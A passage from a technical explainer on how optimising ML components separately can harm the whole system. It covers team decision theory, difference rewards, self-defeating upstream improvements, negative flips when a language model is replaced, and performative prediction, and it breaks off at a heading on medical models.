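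Parts optimised separately can get stuck short of the joint optimum even when the joint loss is convex, if the loss has kinks. Suppose two parts have settings $u$ and $v$ and a joint loss of $2|u-v|+|u+v|$. At $u=v=1$ the loss is 2. If one part moves 0.1 towards zero, the second term falls by 0.1, but the first rises by 0.2 because the parts now disagree. Neither part can reduce the loss alone, although moving both to zero would eliminate it. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so guarantees that require convexity do not cover systems built from neural networks.

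### Teams with different information

The parts of a system usually receive different information as well. Team theory studies groups of agents that share one cost function but not all of their information. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, call a team static if no agent's action affects what another agent observes, and dynamic otherwise. Two warehouses that order goods at the same time, each based on its own local demand, form a static team. A retriever and a language model form a dynamic team, because the retriever's output is part of what the model observes.

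Roy Radner proved in 1962 that, for an important class of static teams, decision rules that are each optimal given the others are also jointly optimal. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) states the theorem for costs that are convex and differentiable in the agents' actions. The theorem also requires a technical condition that rules out some applications, though later work relaxed it. If the cost is quadratic and all uncertainty is Gaussian, the best rules are linear. Without this structure, the problem can be much harder. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

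Witsenhausen showed how much changes when one agent's action affects another's observation. In his example, a system starts at a random position, and two controllers try to bring it to zero. The first controller measures the position exactly but is penalised for any shift it makes. The second can make corrections without penalty but has only a noisy measurement of the shifted position. Nonlinear rules can outperform the best linear ones in this problem, even though the dynamics are linear, the penalties are quadratic and the random variables are Gaussian.

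Suppose the starting position has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the second controller's measurement has an error with standard deviation 1. The penalty is 0.04 times the square of the first controller's shift, plus the square of the final distance from zero. With the best pair of linear rules, the first controller hardly shifts the position and the second subtracts about 96% of what it measures, for an average total penalty of 0.96. A crude nonlinear rule does much better. The first controller moves every positive position to +5 and every negative one to −5, which adds an average penalty of 0.40. These shifts signal the position to the second controller, which can almost always tell +5 from −5 despite the noise and so cancel the position almost exactly.

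The pair of linear rules is also a component-wise optimum. If either controller uses its linear rule, the other's best response, linear or not, is its own linear rule, so improving one controller at a time would never lower the cost from 0.96 to 0.40. As Gupta and colleagues explain, the second controller's best response depends on the first controller's rule, and substituting this response into the cost makes the cost non-convex in the first controller's rule. An optimal pair of rules exists, but nobody knows its exact form.

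Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, note that this would be an ordinary LQG problem if the second controller also had the first one's measurement or action. With the first measurement, the cost would fall to zero, because the second controller would know the distance to correct and its correction adds nothing to the cost. More generally, linear rules remain optimal in LQG teams if, whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also has the first one's information. The language model in the captioning system lacked this information because it received the detector's words but not the picture. Passing the original input along with each upstream output would meet this condition, although the system would still lack the other features of an LQG problem. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample*,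 shows that, with the same division of information, linear rules are optimal for some cost functions and not for others.

### Local objectives that agree with the whole

If a system has no natural separation, its designers can still choose local objectives that agree with the system objective. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem at NASA for systems of many learning agents. Let $G(z)$ be the system objective when the parts together make the choices $z$, and let $g_i(z)$ be the local objective of part $i$. The system is factored if, for every part $i$ and any two configurations $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in that part's choice,

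$$g_i(z)\ge g_i(z')\iff G(z)\ge G(z')$$

With losses in place of rewards, factoredness ensures that lowering a component's loss $\ell_v$ never raises the system's loss $L$, provided the other components stay the same.

The simplest factored design gives every part the system objective itself, but a part may then learn very slowly. If $G$ is the sum of 1,000 independent contributions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the other 999 parts add noise with a standard deviation of about 32 to every part's reward. A difference reward removes much of this noise by subtracting what the system would have achieved with a default action $c_i$ in place of part $i$'s choice:

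$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i)$$

Here $z_{-i}$ stands for the choices of all the other parts. The second term does not depend on part $i$'s choice, so changing that choice changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount, whatever the default action.

Wolpert and Tumer tested difference rewards on a problem in which agents choose when to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors contributes $y\,e^{-y/c}$ to the total enjoyment, where $c$ is a constant, so very quiet and very crowded nights both contribute little. For example, suppose $c=3$ and one agent has to choose between a night with three other visitors and a night with one. The default is to stay at home.

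| Choice | Enjoyment on the chosen night | Total over both nights | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night with three others | 1.05 | 1.77 | −0.05 |
| Night with one other | 1.03 | 2.13 | 0.31 |

An agent that maximised the enjoyment of its own night would join the larger group and lower the total. The difference reward is 0.36 higher for the quieter night, and so is the total.

In simulations with 60 agents, Wolpert and Tumer found that rewarding every agent with the total worked poorly in all versions of the problem. The best difference reward, which used an average action as the default, worked well in all of them. Another default performed badly when agents attended only a few nights, so the default affects how easily agents learn even though it does not affect alignment. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert let each agent decide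 whether to include one faulty sensor in a group whose average error should be close to zero. With 1,000 sensors, agents that used a refined difference reward outperformed a simple search by up to a factor of twenty. Both problems are artificial and have a known $G$, and the sensor runs lasted only 200 steps.

The main practical difficulty is calculating what would have happened under the default action. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that this requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The calculation is easy for a retriever, because developers can run the language model again without documents. The improvement in answer quality, $P_k-P_0$ in the notation of Tian and colleagues, is then the retriever's difference reward. Past rewards alone may not reveal a part's contribution. In an example from *Marginal-Contribution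 Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), two systems have identical agents and identically distributed rewards, but one uses only the first agent's output and the other uses only the second's. Some developers of language-model pipelines instead train models to supply local rewards.

Difference rewards also need not add up to the total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes three agents that together produce 14. Their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to 15, because each agent gets full credit for gains that require several of them. The paper recommends caution about using such credits as learning targets. Shapley values average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. They sum to exactly 14 but take more computation. The surplus in the difference rewards does not affect factoredness, which concerns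 only the effect of changing one agent's choice.

Parts with factored objectives can still get stuck at a component-wise optimum. If both parts of the earlier example use format A, and A is the default, a part that switches to B alone receives a difference reward of −1. Tumer and Wolpert acknowledge that their method leads to a point that no agent can improve alone, which may not be the best point overall.

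### Accidents without component failure

Safety engineers have long dealt with systems whose parts all work as intended but interact badly. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) bases her approach to safety on systems theory. According to *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of the book, her basic insight is that technical failure rarely results from the failure of a single component.

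In a classic example, the designers of a chemical reactor had programmed its control computer to leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. One day a sensor correctly reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added a catalyst and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer followed its instructions and held the flow at its low initial level, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The sensor and the computer had both met their specifications, and making either one more reliable would not have prevented the accident.

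More reliable components can still improve safety in fairly simple electromechanical systems, where most accidents start with a broken part. In complex systems that depend on software, accidents more often result from flawed requirements, such as a missing rule for faults that occur while a reaction is starting.

Learned components make the problem harder. After the reactor accident, investigators could compare each part with its specification, find that both had complied, and conclude that the requirements were wrong. This check is impossible for parts that have no specification, such as those of the captioning system. A component's test error does not show which of its outputs would be dangerous in combination with the other components' behaviour.

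Engineers can specify what the whole system must never do even when they cannot specify a component. A driverless train, for example, must not move while a door is open, and a simple sensor and an interlock can enforce this. Engineers can build such guardrails only where they can identify a hazard in advance and detect it without relying on the learned component. A rule against running people over on open track would still depend on a learned component that recognises people.

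## When improving one component makes the system worse

A self-defeating improvement, as Wu and colleagues define it, lowers an upstream model's loss but raises that of at least one downstream model, even after retraining. If $v'$ is the new version of model $v$, and $w'$ is the version of $w$ retrained to work with it, the two conditions are, for some downstream $w$,

$$\ell_v(v')<\ell_v(v)\quad\text{and}\quad\ell_w(w')>\ell_w(w)$$

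(The formula printed in their paper reads as the opposite condition, but the text around it is clear.)

The condition about retraining excludes a more ordinary kind of failure. Suppose a fraud model reports half the true probability of fraud, so a downstream rule blocks payments that score above 25%, which are more likely than not to be fraudulent. If the model's owners correct the scores without telling anyone, the rule starts to block payments that are 70% likely to be honest. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections. Moving the threshold to 50% fixes the problem, so the improvement is not self-defeating.

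### Three sources of extra error

To explain how the loss can rise despite retraining, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let $R(w\circ v)$ be the expected loss of $w$ when it works from the outputs of $v$, and $R^*$ the lowest loss that any model could achieve from the original data. Let $w^\dagger$ be the best possible way to use the outputs of $v$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best way within the class $\mathcal H$ that the engineers search. Then

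$$R(w\circ v)-R^*=\underbrace{R(w^\dagger\circ v)-R^*}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{R(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}\circ v)-R(w^\dagger\circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}}+\underbrace{R(w\circ v)-R(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}\circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of these.

The upstream error increases if the new outputs lack information that the downstream task needs. For example, a model that learns to separate cats from dogs more sharply may give all dogs nearly the same representation. A downstream model then has little information for telling breeds apart, however well its developers retrain it. Wu and colleagues cite image recognition research in which some training techniques raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, but made its representations less useful for other recognition tasks.

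The downstream approximation error increases if the new outputs contain the information in a form that the downstream class of models cannot use. Suppose small, medium and large parcels have true sizes of 1, 2 and 3, and a downstream model has to pick out the medium ones with a single threshold. If the upstream model swaps the medium and large sizes, reporting 1, 3 and 2, a threshold of 2.5 separates the medium parcels from the rest. If it reports the correct sizes, no single threshold can do so, because the medium parcels lie between the other two.

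Improving the upstream model increases the downstream estimation error if it makes the best downstream model harder to find from the available data. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that learns a curved boundary from six examples. After the upstream model improves, a good boundary still exists, but it is more complicated and six examples are no longer enough to determine it.

More downstream training data can fix the last problem, and a more flexible downstream model can fix the parcel problem, but neither can recover information that the upstream model has discarded.

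### Mistakes that cancel

A component can also depend on its neighbours' errors. Suppose a road camera films two cars. Model $u$ reports whether the first car is in the left or right lane, and model $v$ does the same for the second. Model $w$ receives only these two answers and decides whether the cars are in the same lane. A fault mirrors one image in ten, and on those images both $u$ and $v$ report the wrong lane. The errors cancel, because mirroring an image doesn't change whether two cars share a lane. The team in charge of $u$ then trains it to detect mirrored number plates and correct its answer. This makes $u$ more accurate, but $w$ now gets the mirrored images wrong because $v$ still reports the wrong lane.

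| | Accuracy of $u$ | Accuracy of $v$ | Accuracy of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| After correcting $u$ only | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| After correcting both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining $w$ would not help in the middle row, because $w$ cannot determine from the two answers whether the image was mirrored. If each car is equally likely to be in either lane, 90% is therefore the best it can do. Wu and colleagues call the extra loss upstream compatibility error. It measures how much worse the system does with the actual $v$ than with the best possible $v$ for $u$, which changes when $u$ changes.

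An update can also do harm by making two models more alike. If three models each sort inputs into two classes with independent errors on 10% of inputs, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. Suppose one model is then replaced with another that errs on only 8% of inputs, but always on inputs that a second model also gets wrong. The vote is now wrong on 8.2%, and no other way of combining the three answers could bring this below 8%. Sculley and colleagues note this risk for any system that averages or polls several models. Wu and colleagues expect dependent errors wherever the training targets are related, as when one model predicts whether people will click on an advertisement and another predicts whether they will buy the product.

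Sculley and colleagues call the general problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They apply this to input signals, training settings, the choice of data and nearly every other adjustment. One common source of entanglement is the correction cascade. For example, a team that needs to predict bicycle delivery times may train a small model to correct the output of an existing model for vans. Another team may then add a correction for cargo bicycles on top of that. Each layer fits the errors of the one below. Eventually the system can reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any single component more accurate harms the whole. They recommend teaching the original model to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model.

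### Better depth estimates, worse detectors

The examples so far are constructed. To see whether self-defeating improvements arise in a realistic system, Wu and colleagues built one that detects cars and pedestrians using two side-by-side cameras. An upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. A point with disparity $d$ has depth $z=C/d$, where the constant $C$ depends on the cameras, so nearby points shift more. A fixed program turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separately trained detectors look for cars and pedestrians in it.

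The researchers trained two versions of the upstream model, one to minimise depth error and the other to minimise disparity error. At depth $z$, a small disparity error $\delta$ changes the depth by about $z^2\delta/C$, so the same disparity error changes the depth 16 times as much at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth therefore gives more weight to distant points. The upstream model's official test measured disparity error, which was 1.21 for the version trained on disparity and 1.28 for the version trained on depth.

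Wu and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version. The table gives their average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects or raises fewer false alarms. The last column shows the scores with perfect disparities.

| Detector | Disparity error 1.28 | Disparity error 1.21 | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
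| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The losses on cars are only about one point, and the tables give no margin of error. Both detectors also lost about one point when scored from a bird's-eye view, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all these comparisons use the same two upstream models. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is much harder to dismiss, although only one detector showed it. The other detector's score on the same measure did not change, and its bird's-eye-view score fell by about two points.

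Wu and colleagues propose different causes for the two kinds of loss. They attribute the result for cars to a higher upstream error. Most cars in the data are far away, where the second upstream model is less accurate because its overall improvement comes from points within 20 metres.

This cannot explain the result for pedestrians, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But the detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones had become noisier. Wu and colleagues suggest that these noisy examples made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like, which is a downstream error. To check, they removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data. The better disparities then helped both detectors, raising Point-RCNN from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14.

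This only brought Point-RCNN back to about where it had started, with a score of 34.20 compared with 34.42 using the old disparities and the full training data. Frustum PointNet ended up about three points above its starting score.

The result depends on how the designers measured the upstream component. They called the second version an improvement because it had lower disparity error, which they had trained it to reduce. A team that tested for depth error might have preferred the first version and avoided the problem with cars. But whichever measure the team used, perfect disparities would have raised every score by at least 19 points. An engineer who tested the system only with perfect inputs would have correctly concluded that better disparities are worth having, but would have misjudged the effect of the second version.

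### Simulated repairs

Building a better component just to find out whether it would help is expensive. Nushi and colleagues found a cheaper test for the image-captioning system, in which people correct a component's output by hand. It takes four steps:

1. Crowdworkers rate the system's current captions.
2. Other workers correct the output of one component, for instance by deleting objects that the detector has wrongly listed.
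3. The researchers feed the corrected output to the remaining components and run the system.
4. Crowdworkers rate the new captions.

For the language model, the workers deleted sentences that were clumsy or described implausible situations. Like the language model, they did not see the picture. For the ranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. When the researchers repaired several components, they worked from upstream to downstream, so each group of workers received the corrected output of the previous stage.

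| Repaired component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but repairing the ranker helped more. Correcting the activities in the detector's list did not help at all. Given the right activity, the language model sometimes produced a sentence such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Workers removed the computer from the list, but the new caption was worse than the original. It mentioned a person instead, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses.

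The decline from 57.8% to 57.1% is only 7 images in 1,000. If the repair had changed the verdict on 50 images at random, a net change of 7 in either direction would not be unusual. The individual failures are better evidence of entanglement than this average. The downstream components also stayed unchanged, so a language model retrained on correct activities might have done better.

The captioning system looks fairly well behaved overall. The separate repairs raised the satisfaction rate by 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, a total of 27.5, and all of them together raised it by 29.1. The complete test cost \$1,850. Its main weakness is that human corrections simulate an almost perfect component, while a partial improvement can have the opposite effect, as the experiment with disparities shows. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement.

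### How often better parts help

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, report by contrast that a system's performance often rises with that of each part when the other parts stay fixed. They studied systems that make several calls to language models, such as one that drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, and looked for the best model for each call. Their method repeatedly picks one part and gives it the model that does that part's job best, as judged by another language model. This raised accuracy by 5% to 70% compared with using the same model for every call.

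In one test by Chen and colleagues, the first part of the system has to find a task in a table of 200 entries and the second has to solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but made mistakes in solving it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse. Using Claude for the first part and Gemini for the second gave perfect accuracy. A search that changed one part at a time and scored only the final answer got stuck at a poor combination, probably because a better first part doesn't help while the second part still fails. Scoring each part on its own job avoided this problem, so in this case local objectives led to a better system than end-to-end testing alone. The proof that this method is optimal assumes that a better model for one part never makes another part worse, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is not always true in practice.

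In retrieval-augmented generation, better retrieval usually helps up to a point. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) found gains on every dataset from moving beyond simple word matching, but on most of them the most resource-intensive retriever added little, and sometimes a less intensive one did better. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A new retriever raised retrieval precision from 0.270 to 0.396, but the answers contained no more of the key facts than before. One partial explanation is that passages on the right topic counted toward precision whether or not they contained those facts. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), which tested questions about AI policy, the best combination used the original retriever rather than a version trained for the subject.

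Gains from individual changes may not add up when the changes are combined. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) combined the three changes that had most improved retrieval individually. The expected increase in the retrieval score was 47%, but the actual increase was only 17%. For faithfulness, meaning how closely answers keep to the retrieved documents, the same exercise gave an expected increase of 28% and an actual increase of 32%.

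In most of these results, the improvement to one component was wasted rather than harmful. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) comes closer to showing harm. On two datasets, one training method produced a better retriever but worse answers than a simpler method. Both methods also trained the generator, so the better retriever may not have caused the worse answers.

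### Replacing a language model

Companies that build on a commercial language model have to replace it when the provider retires it. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that this has happened about every 12 months and affects every product built on the model. The new model is usually stronger on general tests, but the company wrote its prompts and surrounding code for the old one.

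Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested the effect of changing the language model in systems that grade search results in place of human assessors. They kept the two grading prompts fixed. UMBRELA has the model grade each passage directly from 0 to 3, while EXAM derives the grade from how well the passage answers a list of questions. On the 2019 test collection, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under UMBRELA, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under EXAM.

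Agreement did rise with each new version of Gemini Flash Lite under both prompts, but when version 3.5 replaced 3.1 under the UMBRELA prompt, 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show these flips because it changes only by the difference between gains and losses. If 10% of answers go from wrong to right and 8% go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 2 points, even though 18% of the answers have changed.

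Language models also vary from one run to the next, so some apparent flips are noise. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate had moved by at least 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had higher average scores than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks, but it did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each. Randomly shuffling the two models' labels produced almost no such changes, so noise is not a plausible explanation. These shares would probably be lower in a typical application, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' answers were often inconsistent.

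Their results on instruction following also show why changing models may cause more problems for a downstream program than for a human reader. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A program that requires an exact format could fail because of differences a person might never notice.

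Some replacements break the system for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined changes to open-source applications and found new models that rejected settings the old ones had accepted. In 14 of 180 confirmed migrations, the failure was silent because the program suppressed the error, and one application identified every dog as a golden retriever.

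None of these studies meets the full definition of a self-defeating improvement. Yu and colleagues deliberately left the prompts unchanged, and Xu and Wu tested the models outside any pipeline. Rewriting a prompt for the new model corresponds to retraining a downstream component and may recover much of the lost performance.

### Users who have learned the old mistakes

The component downstream of a model may be a person. Someone who works with an automated adviser learns where it tends to be wrong and overrules it there. Suppose an update raises the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%, so that it is wrong in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 20. If those 15 are all among the old 20, the user still knows when to overrule it. But the 15 errors may all be new, in cases where the user has learned to trust the advice.

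Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it preserves the trust that users have learned to place in the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of this research, describes an experiment in which people made 150 decisions with an adviser's help. After 75 decisions, the adviser's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Teams did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error, but worse if it did. Participants began to adapt to the new errors, so part of the harm may be temporary. Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Across three high-stakes prediction tasks, models trained on more data were more accurate but often made new mistakes.

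### Remedies

Wu and colleagues suggest constraining a component's outputs to keep the same meaning across versions, for example by calibrating its probabilities. If a score of 30% always means a 30% chance of fraud, downstream teams can set a threshold once and keep it. This would have prevented the trouble with the fraud model, but it wouldn't help with the road camera, where a calibrated $v$ would output 90% confidence on every image and $w$ would still be wrong on one in ten.

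Developers can also penalise negative flips. Bansal and colleagues propose a training objective that charges extra for new errors, which one can write as

$$\ell\big(f_{\text{new}}(x),y\big)\cdot\big(1+\lambda\,\mathbf 1[f_{\text{old}}(x)=y]\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 where the old model was right and 0 elsewhere. A larger $\lambda$ increases compatibility but usually reduces accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, and the benefits vary widely between them.

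Later methods aim to avoid that trade-off. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) sets each parameter to a value between those of the old and new models, and reports fewer negative flips without losing the gain in accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on to a new language model for compatibility with the old one. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced negative flips by about 40%. *MUSCLE* also found that flips were most common where the new model was only slightly better, so a small gain in average accuracy is a poor reason to update. *FlipGuard* (2024) applies the same idea to training on human preferences. All these methods require access to the model's parameters or its training, so customers of a closed model cannot use them.

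Penalising negative flips also protects only whatever relies on a component's correct answers. Correcting $u$ in the road-camera system introduced no negative flips, but the system still got worse because $w$ had relied on $u$'s errors.

Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of the old component until engineers have fully vetted the new one. The copy gradually goes out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions. If the component is a commercial model, this works only until the provider shuts down the old version.

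Testing the whole system before release is the most general safeguard, since it doesn't require knowing in advance what might go wrong. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio does this when it switches models. Its engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail and repeat until every task passes. They then run regression tests on the current workload and extend the set of tasks if anything fails. The first migration took a couple of months, and the procedure reduced this to a couple of weeks.

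Such tests can easily be too small. If an update breaks 1% of requests, a random sample of 100 requests misses the problem 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5%. Running each test once is also unreliable for language models. Xu and Wu cite research on smaller models in which single runs missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

If engineers accept only updates that improve the whole system, they may also reject changes that work only when made together, as with the two data formats. In the road-camera system, they would reject the correction of $u$ and later the correction of $v$, so the perfect score would depend on both models continuing to make the same mistakes. Engineers would have to suspect that the models are entangled before they thought to test the two corrections together.

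## Accurate predictions that change the outcome

A component's predictions can change the events they describe, because people and programs act on those predictions. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative (*Performative Prediction*, 2020).

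The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, since any authoritative forecast would alter the economy it described. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the 1954 argument in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome of publishing the forecast $p$, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph must cross or touch the line where outcome and forecast are equal, so at least one forecast comes true after publication. The argument does not show that this forecast leads to a good outcome.

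### An accurate forecast and a better false one

Suppose an education department publishes a forecast $p$ of the share of pupils who will drop out of school. High forecasts discourage pupils and teachers, so the actual rate is

$$R(p)=0.1+0.5\,p$$

| Published forecast | Actual dropout rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 20% | 20% | none |
| 40% | 30% | 10 points |

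Only the forecast of 20% is accurate. A false forecast of 0% would halve the number of dropouts, but a department that judges its forecasters by their error would reject it.

This does not mean the department should publish 0%. The formula assumes people believe the forecast, and fewer would believe the next one after a year in which the department predicted no dropouts and a tenth of pupils left. The figure may also guide the budget, and a department that plans for no dropouts will hire nobody to help the pupils who leave. Someone would also have to decide which falsehoods are good for the public, and outsiders would struggle to check those decisions.

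The department has honest alternatives to the false forecast. It could give the accurate forecast only to its budget planners, although the dropout rate would then depend on what everyone else believes without it. It could also try to weaken the forecast's effect on the dropout rate. If extra support for pupils reduced the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.2, the accurate forecast would be 12.5%, and the department would get three quarters of the gain from the false forecast. Training the forecaster cannot produce this improvement, because the coefficient is not one of the model's parameters.

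### Warnings that make themselves false

A forecast can reduce the harm it predicts. Suppose a health agency predicts that a share $p$ of a city's residents will catch an infection, and higher forecasts make people more careful, so the actual share is $0.3 - 0.5p$. Without a forecast, people behave as if $p$ were zero, and 30% catch it. The only accurate forecast is 20%. If the agency instead publishes 30%, only 15% catch it. That forecast is wrong by 15 points, but it prevents more infections than the accurate one.

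This warning can be stated truthfully as "30% will fall ill unless people take more care", and an outcome of 15% does not refute it. But nobody can observe the same city without the warning, so an agency that exaggerated a small danger and one that averted a large danger may have identical records.

### Retraining, stable points and optima

For a model with parameters $\theta$, Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Its performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

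$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performative optimum $\theta_{PO}$ minimises this risk. A performatively stable point $\theta_{PS}$ only has to be the best model for the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

If engineers retrain a stable model on fresh data, they get the same model back.

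Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex in the parameters, with a curvature of at least $\gamma$. Its gradient must be smooth, changing by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or the data. Finally, the data must not react too strongly. If changing the parameters by a distance $d$ shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$, the requirement is

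$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$.

In the dropout example with squared loss, $\beta=\gamma$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the distance halves each time. A department that first forecasts 0% and then publishes last year's rate each year will forecast 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on, approaching 20%. The forecast error shrinks each year while the dropout rate rises.

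If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 whenever it is above, retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants adjust their records, such as the number of credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds if applicants could change little, but failed to settle if they could change a lot. The theorem requires convexity, so it does not cover neural networks in general.

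Stable points and optima can differ. Suppose the education department applies squared loss to each pupil separately, with an outcome of 1 for a dropout and 0 for anyone else. The performative risk is then

$$R(p)\,(1-p)^2+\big(1-R(p)\big)\,p^2=0.1+0.3\,p$$

The stable point is still 20%, with a risk of 0.16, but the optimum is the false forecast of 0%, with a risk of 0.10. This forecast also leads to fewer dropouts, but only by luck, because squared loss is low when outcomes are easy to predict, whether or not they are good. If $0.1+0.5p$ were the graduation rate instead, a forecast of 0% would still minimise the loss, but it would reduce graduation from 20% to 10%.

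Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish these two ways of lowering the risk as learning and steering. If $\phi$ is the model now in use,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

A new model can reduce its loss by fitting current data better or by shifting the data towards something easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, plus 0.2 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time. The performative optimum is a forecast of 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable,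 which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

Stable points and optima are close together when predictions have little influence. Perdomo and colleagues show that they are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most $L$ times any change in the data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions have more influence, a model can remain calibrated after deployment, even within a very wide range of subgroups, and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, a forecast of 50% that makes an event happen half the time is as well calibrated as a forecast of 99% that makes it happen 99% of the time.

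Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. If a department publishes a forecast of 20% every year, each year's outcome will confirm it, and the department's data will never show what a different forecast would have done.

### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

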